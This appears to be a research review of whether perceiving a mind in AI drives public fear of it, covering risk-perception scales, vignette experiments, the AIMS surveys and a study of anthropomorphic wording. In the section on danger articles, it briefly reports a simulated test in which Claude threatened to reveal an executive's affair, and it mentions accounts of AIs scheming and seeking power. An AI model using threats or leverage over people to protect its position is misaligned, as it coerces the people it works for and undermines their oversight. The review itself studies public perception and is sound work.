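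According to Dove (2019), in *Public dread of nuclear power limits its deployment*, both groups saw the same statistics for each technology, including the number of deaths in its worst accident, but only one group saw the technologies' names. That group chose 40% less nuclear power. The difference is equivalent to about 40 large reactors, according to Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019).

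The stated hazard was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. Perceived mind cannot explain it either, since presumably nobody thinks a reactor has a mind. People can therefore resist a technology much more than its accident record would suggest, even when it does not seem to think or feel. A similar gap for AI would not show that perceived mind had caused it.

Abdulla and colleagues attribute the gap to dread, but the word "nuclear" also reminds people of radioactive waste, weapons and political arguments, and it may have changed how much harm participants expected. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. Someone with such beliefs could read the death toll of the worst past accident and still expect a worse one,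 while participants who did not know they were looking at nuclear power had no reason to expect that. Dafoe and colleagues found the same problem with invented countries, when adding one fact about a country changed what people assumed about its other characteristics.

The choices also did not affect anyone's electricity bill. Axios noted that high construction costs and cheap natural gas were holding back American nuclear power more than public fear was.

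An AI version of the study could ask people to choose among several systems for deciding which hospital patients to treat first. Everyone would see the same error rates and numbers of patients harmed. One group would see no names, a second would read that one option was AI software, and a third would also read that this software sets its own goals. The difference in choices between the first two groups would show the effect of the AI label, as in the nuclear study. The difference between the last two would come closer to measuring the effect of perceived mind, if the researchers also checked whether the third group expected more harm.

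### What the scales leave out

The nine scales in the Basel Risk Norms cover whether a risk is voluntary, immediate, controllable, new, fatal, known to the people exposed, known to science, able to kill many people at once, and dreaded. The Italian scales are nearly the same. None of the scales in either set covers whether the source of the risk can think, feel or want anything. The psychometric paradigm can therefore explain fear of AI without referring to perceived mind, but its data cannot show that perceived mind is irrelevant, because the scales did not measure it. Hussain and colleagues warn that researchers choose the scales and may not have considered some qualities that matter to the public.

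Controllability is the scale most likely to be related to perceived mind. People who think an AI has plans of its own may consider it harder to control, and dread it for that reason. Adjusting for dread would then remove part of the effect of perceived mind, just as adjusting for perceived risk would. Feeling unable to control an AI could also lead people to see a mind in it. In the marble experiment that Waytz described, people who could not control the marbles were more likely to say that the marbles had intentions. A single survey in which people rated AI as both uncontrollable and having a mind could not distinguish these possibilities.

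Combining controllability with the other dread scales makes the problem worse. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined how Americans perceived Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together for all four, but for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. Carbone and colleagues found that two factors fitted their Italian data acceptably, so the split may not occur with digital hazards. If it does, two AI products could have the same dread score, one because people think it could kill them and the other because they cannot stop it or opt out. Only the second reason is obviously connected with agency.

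Perceived mind could have a large effect on the risk ratings of a few hazards even though Hussain and colleagues explained 82% of the variation in ratings with nine scales. A quality that affects only a few hazards explains little of the variation across a thousand, however much it matters for those few. Suppose that 20 of the 1,004 sources of risk seem to have minds, and that this raises their risk ratings by a full standard deviation, which is a large effect. The share of variation it explains is the proportion of hazards affected, times the proportion unaffected, times the square of the effect: 0.02 × 0.98 × 1², or about 2%, which would be easy to overlook.

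Hussain and colleagues supplemented the nine scales with data on the words that people associate with each risk, which raised the explained variation from 82% to 91%. Much of the improvement came from the emotions connected with a word and from how common the word is. They did not check for qualities connected with minds.

Researchers have overlooked an important quality before. In *Perceived risk and tampering with nature*, Sjöberg (2000) asked about nuclear waste and a nuclear disaster like Chernobyl. The belief that a technology tampers with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional dimensions did, and once it was included, those dimensions added little or nothing to the prediction. Perceived mind could be a similar omission. It could also overlap with tampering, since some people may think that building a machine with a mind is unnatural. A researcher who added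 only questions about mind might then attribute a more general discomfort to perceived mind.

### How much the dimensions explain

Sjöberg, one of the paradigm's main critics, argues that it succeeds partly because of averaging. Most studies average people's ratings of each hazard before looking for relationships. The dimensions then seem to explain 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk, but Sjöberg puts the figure at about 20% for individual ratings.

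Both figures can be correct for the same data. Suppose the variation in individual risk ratings adds up to 100 units. Differences in dread between hazards account for 20 units, other differences that everybody agrees on account for 5, and personal opinions and careless answers account for 75. Dread then explains 20% of the variation. Averaging the answers of 75 people divides the personal part by 75, which leaves 1 unit. Dread now accounts for 20 of the remaining 26 units, or 77%, although individual ratings are no easier to predict.

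Averaging explains only part of the difference. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* that most studies without averaging had also changed the question. These studies examined why one person considers a hazard riskier than another person does, rather than why people consider one hazard riskier than another. Using data from Santiago, Chile, Bronfman and colleagues separated the two changes and found that each reduced the explained variation by a similar amount.

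The studies that include AI show the same contrast between comparing risks and comparing people. The nine scales explained 82% of the differences between the average ratings of 1,004 risks. The Italian study compared people's views of one hazard at a time. In it, dread explained only 22% of the differences in how risky people thought generative AI was (correlation 0.47, squared) and 7% of the differences for sharing information on social media.

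Perceived mind could help explain why people fear AI more than electricity, even if those who see the most mind in AI are no more afraid of it than anyone else. Similarly, if researchers averaged the mind and fear ratings for each of a dozen AI products and correlated the averages, they could find a strong relationship even if perceived mind did little to predict any one person's fear.

Sjöberg also objects that researchers have treated dread as a cause of perceived risk, when people probably dread something because they already think it is dangerous. One of the Basel questions is whether people can think about a risk calmly or have great dread of it. This is close to asking whether they are afraid, so using the answer to explain fear of AI is nearly circular. Controllability, lethality and involuntary exposure are more informative because a person could rate a hazard highly on all three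 without being afraid of it.

In *Explaining Individual Risk Perception* (2004), Sjöberg analyzed a survey of 2,523 people in Swedish municipalities that were debating whether to accept nuclear waste. Four factors explained about 65% of the variation in how people rated the waste's risk: their views on radiation, their attitude to nuclear power, how severe they thought the consequences would be, and a tendency to rate every risk high or low. Newness again mattered very little. Some of these factors are close to perceived risk itself, since people who oppose nuclear power are likely to call its waste dangerous, but Sjöberg rejects the criticism that his measures merely overlap with it in meaning. The last factor matters for research on AI because someone who rates every risk high will also rate AI's risk high, whatever they think about its mind.

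### Whether lay ratings are mistakes

In *Rating the Risks*, the experts' ratings followed death estimates and the public's did not. In his 1987 article, Slovic accepted that lay people sometimes lack information, but thought their idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that death counts leave out, such as whether people consented to a risk, whether they can control it, and whether those who bear it also receive the benefits. Someone may therefore object more strongly to a small risk because a company imposed it on them, without misjudging how small it is.

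Other judgments look more like errors. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American analysis, estimated that the worst credible nuclear accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, far below the 100,000 or more deaths that many respondents expected. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the estimate leaves out later cancer deaths, which respondents may have included.

Giving people accurate figures is one way to tell errors from values, because errors should shrink while objections based on fairness or consent should remain. In the nuclear experiment, people who saw the name still chose less nuclear power despite having the figures. They may have objected to leaving radioactive waste to later generations, which would support Slovic's view, or they may not have believed the figures.

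Experts' ratings are not a neutral standard. Sjöberg notes that the experts in the original comparison were a very small group of professional risk assessors, who rated hazards from many fields outside their own. Later studies found that specialists rated risks lower than the public did mainly when they were responsible for managing those risks. Nuclear technology experts rated nuclear power as much less risky than the public did, but agreed with the public about radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas. AI developers may likewise worry less about their own products than about other people's.

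Dread scores can reflect concerns about consent and fairness, which are not part of hazard. A family that never agreed to let a program decide its welfare payments could reasonably rate the program high on involuntary exposure. This would raise the program's dread score above what its expected harm alone would justify, even if the family felt angry but not afraid. Pollsters who want to know whether people fear AI too much would need to ask separately whether a system is frightening and whether it is unfair.

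## Experiments that change how much mind an AI seems to have

Since the standard risk scales have no questions about minds, the most direct way to find out whether a perceived mind frightens people is to vary how much mind a machine seems to have and measure their fear. Researchers usually do this by randomly assigning participants different descriptions of what a machine can think, feel or decide. Random assignment spreads anxious people, and people who readily see minds in things, about evenly across the groups.

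### Machines that seem to feel

The early experiments measured unease rather than fear of harm. They built on the uncanny valley, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970: people's liking for robots drops when the robots look almost human. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that such robots are unnerving because their looks suggest a mind, particularly the capacity to feel.

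In the first experiment, about 120 people watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw it from behind, with only the wiring visible. Those who saw the face found Kaspar more unnerving (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale) and thought it more capable of feeling, but no more capable of planning.

Because a face could be unnerving for other reasons, the next experiment used only text. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, a second that it could plan ahead and act independently, and a third that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the normal computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel.

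The difference between the computer that could feel and the one that could plan is about 3.7 standard deviations, several times what psychologists call a large effect. With only about 15 people in each group, the exact size is unreliable. The comparison was also uneven, because the text about feelings raised ratings of the computer's experience by 3.5 points, almost the whole length of the scale, while the text about planning raised ratings of its agency by only 2.1. People already thought that ordinary computers had some agency, so the computer that could plan was less surprising.

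Machines that seem to feel may unnerve people only because they are surprising. In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man, and this time less capacity to feel caused more unease. A man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear scored 2.88 for unease, compared with 1.88 for a normal man and 1.98 for a man who could not plan. Gray and Wegner concluded that people are uneasy when something violates their expectations about who can feel. If so, perceived mind is not frightening in itself, and machines that seem to feel should become less unnerving as people get used to them.

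Participants rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt. None of these words implies danger, since someone can find a doll creepy without expecting it to hurt them.

*The uncanny of mind in a machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which participants read short descriptions of imaginary robots. They found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan, but they also found the planning robot eerier than one that was only a tool. Agency therefore seems to add some unease as well.

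### Machines that read minds

A machine can also be eerie because of what it knows about the user's mind. *Mind-Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) described a robot called Ellix, which had over 100 sensors and monitored people's eyes, faces, voices and posture. One version of Ellix could detect people's thoughts, such as what they wanted to do. Another could detect their feelings, and a third had the sensors but no special ability to analyze people.

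In an experiment with 335 Americans, a robot that read thoughts scored 4.01 for eeriness on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.37 for one that read emotions (d = 0.35). The emotion-reading robot was no eerier than one that read neither, which scored 3.50. In a second experiment with 536 people, the gap between the thought-reading and emotion-reading robots was nearly the same (d = 0.37).

This order is the reverse of the Delta-Cray result, where feelings were the eerie part. Grundke and colleagues think this is because people are used to others noticing their emotions and have learned to control what they show, but have no practice in hiding their thoughts. If so, the unease is a response to losing control. It could also be a response to hazard, since a robot that knows what people intend to do could tell an employer or the police. Neither text described Ellix as having feelings of its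 own, so an AI can become eerier without seeming any more able to feel. The two mind-reading robots also caused similar levels of concern about human identity, which doesn't support the idea that people dislike such machines for rivaling humans.

Effects found with text may not carry over to machines that people can see. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke describes two further experiments, with 559 and 396 participants, that used videos of a person harming a robot. Changing the robot's mental capacities did not produce the predicted aversion. Participants were instead put off by how incompetent the robot seemed.

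### Robots that could outperform or disobey people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) asked about threat directly. They showed participants a video of either an android, which closely resembles a person, or a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but is obviously a machine. They also told some participants that the robot could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks. Among these participants, those who saw the android found robots significantly more threatening than those who saw the humanoid did. Among participants who were told nothing about the robot's abilities, perceived threat did not differ significantly between the two groups.

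Human-likeness therefore mattered only in combination with ability. The equation fear = a + b(mind) + c(hazard) cannot represent this, because in it perceived mind adds the same amount of fear at every level of hazard. If the result also holds for perceived mind, chattiness would make a powerful system more frightening but would not have that effect in a robot puppy. However, looking human is different from seeming to have a mind, and ability is different from hazard. A robot that beats everybody at chess is harmless, but a warehouse worker may lose her job to a robot that does it better than she does.

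A robot's looks and its perceived mind can have different effects. In *I, Robot*, Müller and colleagues (2020) had students rate photographs of 12 robots, from plainly mechanical to almost human. The more human the robots looked, the more damage students expected them to do to people and human identity, apparently because they blurred the line between humans and machines. A study of 60 students also measured perceived mind. Perceived experience did not explain why the humanlike robots blurred the line, and perceived agency helped to explain it only in the comparison of humanoids with androids.

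Students who saw more mind in the mechanical robots expected more damage from them (a correlation of 0.37 for agency and 0.49 for experience). For androids, both correlations were below 0.2 and could have been due to chance. Müller and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a mind seems natural in an android but out of place in a mechanical robot. This resembles Gray and Wegner's point about expectations.

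Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied robots' autonomy instead of their looks. According to Pauketat and colleagues, participants who learned that robots were autonomous saw them as a greater threat to human safety, resources, identity and uniqueness, and were more supportive of halting robotics research. Autonomy seems to increase both kinds of perceived threat in intergroup threat theory, realistic and symbolic.

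Autonomy can also be attractive. In an experiment reported in *Robocalypse? Yes, Please!*, 163 German students read about a robot called VIVA with either high or low autonomy. Those who read about the more autonomous robot said they felt more torn about it, but they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings when asked about these separately. The difference in feeling torn was also not statistically reliable in an analysis with further controls.

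### Corion, the autonomous or sentient assistant

Most of these studies varied one capacity at a time or used small samples. Pauketat and colleagues ran a larger, more systematic series of four experiments with 2,702 American participants. They had registered their predictions in advance. Everyone read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information.

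The autonomous version included seven statements about Corion's autonomy, including that it could turn itself on at any time and that it acted independently. In the example that followed, a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, and Corion turned itself on, lost interest in its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. In the version without autonomy, Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on. In the sentient version, Corion had moods and emotions and felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while in the version without sentience it felt nothing.

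All participants then read the same story about Corion's workday, in which the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Afterwards they rated how much mind Corion seemed to have and how harmful "robots/AIs" in general might be, for example to future generations. They also reported whether they supported bans on certain kinds of advanced AI.

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth used all four combinations of the two, so some people read about a Corion that was autonomous but could not feel, and others about one that could feel but not act on its own. For these two experiments, the paper reports F values, which can be converted to effect sizes with the formula d = 2√(F/df), where df is the number of participants minus the number of groups. For the effect of autonomy on perceived harm in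 the third experiment, F was 10.44 and df was 741 − 4 = 737, so d = 2√(10.44/737) = 0.24.

| Experiment | Description | Participants | Effect on perceived mind (d) | Effect on perceived harm (d) | Harm effect divided by mind effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | 254 | 1.47 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Sentient | 256 | 2.14 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Autonomous | 741 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 3 | Sentient | 741 | 2.49 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.01 |
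| 4 | Autonomous | 1,451 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Sentient | 1,451 | 1.97 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.03 |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. The effects were small and shrank as the samples grew, with an average of about 0.16 when weighted by sample size. With an effect that size, a person who read about an autonomous Corion would give a higher harm rating than a person who read about the other kind about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if autonomy had no effect. The result of the fourth experiment was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043).

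Sentience raised perceived harm in the second experiment but not in the two larger ones that followed.

### Why the ratio is not a slope

The last column of the table divides the rise in perceived harm by the rise in perceived mind. In the first experiment, perceived harm rose by 0.28 standard deviations and perceived mind by 1.47, which gives 0.28 / 1.47 = 0.19. This ratio may not be a reliable estimate of b, the amount of fear that each unit of perceived mind adds, but if it were, a full standard deviation of extra mind would add about a fifth of a standard deviation of perceived harm.

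This would be correct only if the description affected perceived harm entirely through perceived mind. Economists call a variable that meets this condition an instrument. Corion's autonomy almost certainly fails the condition. A machine that switches itself on and abandons its work is harder to control than one that stays off, and a reader could judge such a machine dangerous without thinking about minds.

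The two ratings were also about different things, since participants rated Corion's mind but the harmfulness of AI in general. Someone could have become quite wary of Corion while changing their opinion of AI only a little, so the ratio may understate how much the description affected fear of Corion itself.

The third experiment shows most clearly that perceived harm does not rise with perceived mind at a single rate. The figures for autonomy suggest that each unit of perceived mind adds 0.29 units of perceived harm. At that rate, the sentient description, which raised perceived mind by 2.49, should have raised perceived harm by about 0.72, but it had no detectable effect on perceived harm. People can evidently come to see far more mind in an AI without thinking it more harmful, if the added mind consists mainly of feelings.

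This is strong evidence against the general claim that any kind of perceived mind increases fear. It does not rule out the narrower claim that only perceived agency does. But agency is also the part of perceived mind most closely connected with hazard, so the narrower claim is harder to distinguish from the view that people fear what they think could hurt them.

### Why sentience mattered only once

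The text in the second experiment did not specify whether Corion could act on its own. Readers told that Corion could feel rated its autonomy 1.64 standard deviations higher than those told that it could not. In the third experiment, which stated how autonomous Corion was, sentience raised perceived autonomy by only about 0.45 standard deviations. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience alarmed people in the second experiment because they assumed a machine with feelings would also be autonomous.

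The increases in perceived harm are roughly consistent with the increases in perceived autonomy. In the first experiment, the autonomous description raised perceived autonomy by 3.20 standard deviations and perceived harm by 0.28, or about 0.09 per standard deviation of perceived autonomy. At that rate, an increase of 1.64 in perceived autonomy would add about 0.14 to perceived harm. The observed increase was 0.32, but with 256 people the margin of error is about ±0.25, so the difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, the same ratio would give an increase of about 0.04, which is too small to detect.

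Pauketat and colleagues considered two other explanations for why sentience had no effect in the third experiment. The experiment used the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", which might have clashed with what readers thought the words meant. But the fourth experiment dropped the labels, and sentience still had no effect. The third experiment also took place after the release of ChatGPT, when the news was full of AI. This may have changed how people reacted to sentience, and none of the experiments can rule that out.

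Sympathy may have played a part too. Both sentience and autonomy made people more likely to agree that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, and in the third experiment sentience had the stronger effect. Everyone read the same workday story, in which Corion's boss blamed it and kept it late, but the story probably encouraged more pity in people who had been told that Corion could feel. A story in which Corion had power over somebody else might have produced a different result.

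### Support for bans

Autonomy did not change support for bans in any experiment. Sentience increased that support in the second experiment (d = 0.30), decreased it slightly in the third and had no effect in the fourth. The autonomy results appear to conflict with an earlier finding by Złotowski and colleagues that autonomy increased support for halting robotics research.

The experiments rule out a large effect of autonomy on support for bans, but they could easily have missed a small one. People who thought AI more harmful were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If autonomy affected support for bans only by raising perceived harm, the expected effect in the first experiment would be its effect on perceived harm times the correlation between perceived harm and support, or about 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14. The observed effect was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish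 from zero with 254 people. In the fourth experiment, the expected effect would be only about 0.06, and even a study of 1,451 people would usually fail to detect it.

Pauketat and colleagues also combined all their outcomes and found that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70). The average includes ratings of Corion's mind and of how AI deserves to be treated, where sentience had its largest effects, so the difference does not mean that sentience frightened people more.

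### Articles with and without human-like wording

Many people read news articles saying that an AI "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that this wording misleads the public about what AI is and how dangerous it might be. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science.

Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and then answered questions again. The articles were about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Hou and colleagues made two versions of each set of excerpts. In one, they removed human-like wording without changing the facts, either by replacing verbs associated with people or by rewriting sentences so that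 AI was a tool somebody used. For example, they changed a statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" to say that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues tested its effect on 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favored no effect for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. For loss of control, the outcome closest to fear, the data were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one.

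A Bayes factor depends on the effect size assumed under the rival hypothesis. For loss of control, Hou and colleagues assumed an effect of around half a point on a five-point scale, which is larger than most of the effects in the Corion experiments. In the first Corion experiment, the autonomous description raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale, equivalent to a third of a point on a five-point scale.

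For articles about language models alone, the result for loss of control was inconclusive. Relative to where they started, readers of the human-like version ended up about 0.12 points more worried than readers of the plain version. When Hou and colleagues assumed a smaller typical effect, the data favored neither hypothesis. For recommendation systems, the difference was about half as large and in the opposite direction. The study is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect of wording, but it cannot rule out a small one.

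The articles' topic mattered more than their wording. Agreement that humans could lose control fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The fall itself means little, because the later questions described more extreme possibilities. But everyone answered the same questions, so the 0.37-point gap between the groups, about three times the largest difference made by wording, probably reflects the articles. Language models may seem more like minds than recommendation systems do, but they may also seem more capable, and the study measured neither impression.

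### Articles about danger

A fifth group of 97 people read about catastrophic risks from AI. Their articles included a *New York Times* report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and a study by the AI company Anthropic in which its model, Claude, threatened to reveal an executive's affair in a simulated test. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all.

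In one group, participants' ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while ratings in the other four groups rose slightly. Participants in the first group also lost confidence in safety testing. Their answers about who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace workers changed little.

Hou and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after reading, so they classed the change in this group's concern about losing control as inconclusive. But agreement fell by only 0.14 points in this group, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the others. The later questions were harder to agree with, so the danger articles probably made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

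These articles may also have made people describe AI in more human terms. Before and after reading, participants wrote a few sentences about a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. A language model counted the human-like phrases, and the researchers checked a sample of its work. The average count rose in the group that read about danger. If fear led people to see more mind in AI, that would reverse the usual claim that perceived mind leads to fear. It would also agree with Morewedge's finding that people were more likely to suspect an intentional partner after losing money.

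However, the evidence for this is weak. The Bayes factor was 2.67, meaning that the data were 2.67 times as likely if there was a change as if there was none. The paper's main text calls this strong evidence, but its appendix classes anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive. Someone who had thought a change was as likely as not should now put its probability at about 73%.

Even if the increase were definite, it could have several causes. The pictures before and after were different, and the second may have been easier to describe in human terms. The danger articles also contained many descriptions of AIs scheming and seeking power, which Hou and colleagues left in. Readers may have copied that vocabulary, although the human-like wording in the neutral articles about language models did not spread to readers' descriptions. Reading about Claude's threat may instead have convinced them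 that AI really does pursue goals. In that case, evidence about agency could explain the increase without fear.

A better test would add articles about dangerous AI with no apparent goals, such as a program that gives patients the wrong dose because of a faulty sensor. If readers of those articles also began to describe chatbots in more human terms, fear would be the more likely cause.

### New facts and new words

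The Corion experiments found an effect on perceived harm and the article experiment mostly did not, but the studies changed very different things. Pauketat and colleagues told one group that Corion had capacities that the other group's machine lacked. In the first experiment, ratings of Corion's autonomy averaged 75 out of 100 in one group and 12 in the other. Hou and colleagues gave both groups the same information about technologies they already knew. Almost 90% of their participants had used a chatbot, so one more article saying that chatbots "think" was unlikely to change their view much.

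Hou and colleagues did not measure how much mind readers saw in the systems, so it is unclear whether the wording failed to change perceived mind or changed it without affecting fear. Only the second result would count against the claim that fear follows perceived mind. Asking readers whether the systems could plan or feel would have distinguished the two.

Even if the claim were true, an effect of wording would be very hard to detect. If human-like wording raised perceived mind by 0.3 standard deviations, and each unit of perceived mind added 0.19 units of fear (the ratio from the first Corion experiment), fear would rise by about 0.06 units. A study would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and Hou and colleagues had about 360.

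Hou and colleagues' result is still more relevant to critics of human-like wording, because an editor can replace "thinks" with "processes" but cannot change what the system does. If the choice of verb had a large effect on readers' fears after one sitting, this study should have found it.

### From the page to the public

Participants in vignette experiments are told to accept as fact what they would normally judge for themselves. Those who read that Corion was sentient rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 in the second experiment. When Ladak and colleagues asked about existing AIs on a similar scale, no product scored above 17 for experience. The experiments thus compare a machine that feels nothing with one that almost nobody thinks exists, so differences between real products are likely to have much smaller effects.

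Most participants in the larger studies came from Prolific or MTurk, websites where people take surveys for money. Those who sign up are probably more comfortable with technology than the general public. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 61% were under 40 and Democrats outnumbered Republicans. Random assignment makes the groups in each experiment comparable, but it does not make the sample representative of the country. Nearly all the samples were also American or European, so the results may not hold elsewhere, such as in Japan.

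Participants gave all their ratings within minutes of reading. Fear might fade by the next day, or build up over years of headlines, which a single session could not detect. People who talk to a chatbot every day have far more evidence about it than a page of text provides, so experiments with chatbots that people already use are needed too.

None of these experiments varied hazard separately from perceived mind, which is their most serious gap for this question. Yogeeswaran and colleagues came closest, by varying a robot's abilities and its looks. The danger articles changed how hazardous AI seemed, but they also described it as scheming. The experiments therefore cannot estimate c or test the strong version of the claim.

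A few extra sentences about Corion would be enough to separate the effect of autonomy from that of hazard. Half of each group could read that Corion controls a hospital's drug supply and has made serious errors. The other half could read that it sorts photographs on a computer with no internet connection, and that anyone can switch it off. If autonomy still raised perceived harm when Corion could only sort photographs, people would be afraid of perceived agency for some reason other than the damage they thought it could do. If autonomy mattered only in the hospital, people would be treating it much as an engineer might, as something that makes a dangerous system worse.

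## Surveys that measure mind attribution and fear together

The experimenters told people what a machine could think or feel, while survey researchers can ask people how much mind they already see in AI and how threatening they find it. In a large American survey with questions on both, the people who saw the most mind in AI felt slightly less threatened than others. If perceived mind makes AI frightening, they should have felt the most threatened.

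### The AIMS survey

Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people regard AI and other nonhumans, began the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in late 2021. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) recruited American adults for the survey through online panel companies, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

Participants rated current "robots/AIs" from 0 to 100 on four capacities: experiencing emotions, having feelings, thinking analytically and being rational. The average was their score for perceived mind. To measure perceived threat, the survey had them rate their agreement, on a seven-point scale, that AIs may be harmful to them personally, to people in the USA and to future generations. Because these statements are about possible harm, the threat score reflects perceived risk as well as fear. A third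 score was the average of their support for global bans on developing sentient AI, "AI-enhanced humans" and hybrids of robots and humans.

In Pauketat and colleagues' summary of the 2021 results, AIs scored 63 for analytical thinking and 51 for rationality, but about 34 each for emotions and feelings. Even 34 is twice the highest experience rating that Ladak and colleagues' participants gave any AI product. The AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" included virtual copies of human brains and machines that may exist in the future, so some people may have rated robots they had seen in films. Among participants with an opinion, 64% agreed that AIs may harm people in the USA, and 69% agreed that they may harm future generations.

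The researchers repeated the survey in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and again in 2024. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025. The table shows the share of all participants who thought that some AI was already sentient, and the share of those with an opinion who wanted to ban its development.

| Wave | Participants | Think sentient AI exists | Support a ban on sentient AI |
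|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 16% | 58% |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 18% | 62% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 17% | 66% |

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 results from the first two waves and found significant changes in only nine. Perceived threat and perceived mind both rose, and the rise in perceived mind was mainly in analytical thinking. These increases could mean that fear follows perceived mind, but media exposure could also have raised both scores. People reported reading and watching more about AI in 2023, when much of the news was about its risks.

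Later figures fit the claim less well. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports an average threat score of 4.72 in 2024, up from 4.52 for the first two waves combined. Average perceived mind was 45.6, slightly below the earlier 46.2, and the share of people who thought sentient AI existed hardly changed. Americans apparently became more worried about AI, and more supportive of banning sentient AI, without attributing more mind to AI.

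The 2021 and 2023 waves had no questions about human extinction. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, included two in a separate survey of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. The first was whether AI was likely to cause human extinction. The second, repeated from the polling company YouGov, was how concerned people were that AI could end the human race. Concern was slightly higher than in YouGov's April poll. The researchers combined the first question with two others, on whether humans could control powerful AI and how important AI safety was, into a measure of risk. People who scored high on it also tended to score high on perceived threat, but tended to see less mind in language models.

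### More mind, slightly less threat

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) has the clearest figures, from a combined sample of 2,401 people in the 2021 and 2023 waves. The table shows how five characteristics correlated with perceived mind, perceived threat and support for the three bans.

| Characteristic | Perceived mind | Perceived threat | Support for bans |
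|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | – | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Tendency to anthropomorphize technology | 0.68 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Belief that machines have spirits | 0.59 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Exposure to AI | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Conservative politics | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The correlation of −0.15 between perceived mind and threat is weak. Someone who rates AI's mind 24 points higher, about one standard deviation, would typically score only a quarter of a point lower on the seven-point threat scale. Perceived mind accounts for about 2% of the variation in threat scores. But with 2,401 people, the margin of error is about ±0.04, so a positive correlation is very unlikely to have come out negative by chance.

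Perceived threat predicted policy views much better than perceived mind did. It had a correlation of 0.47 with support for bans, whereas people who saw more mind in AI were slightly less likely to support them.

Seeing a mind in AI correlated much more strongly with concern for AI than with fear of it. Participants imagined a future in which sentient AI was common and rated how necessary advocacy for AI rights would be. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with perceived mind. People who think a machine can suffer may see it mainly as a possible victim.

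*World-Making* gives only combined correlations, so it does not show whether the link between perceived mind and perceived threat changed after ChatGPT. Its regressions use both to predict what people expect of the future, such as whether humans will treat sentient AI cruelly, so they do not estimate the effect of perceived mind on fear.

The four capacities on the AIMS scale also leave out acting on one's own goals, the capacity that mattered most in the Corion experiments. An AI could score 100 on all four even if it only ever did what its user asked. The survey's anthropomorphism scale comes closer to measuring this capacity because it includes questions about whether the average computer has "a mind of its own" and whether the average AI has intentions. That scale too had a slightly negative correlation with threat, but it combines these questions with others about consciousness and emotions.

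In their separate 2023 survey, Pauketat and colleagues asked about 14 capacities of language models, and the answers fell into three groups. The largest combined thinking with social abilities, such as being rational and being friendly with humans. The second, self-direction, included seeking power, having motivations and deciding on goals. The third covered emotions and feelings. People apparently thought that a language model with its own goals was also likely to seek power.

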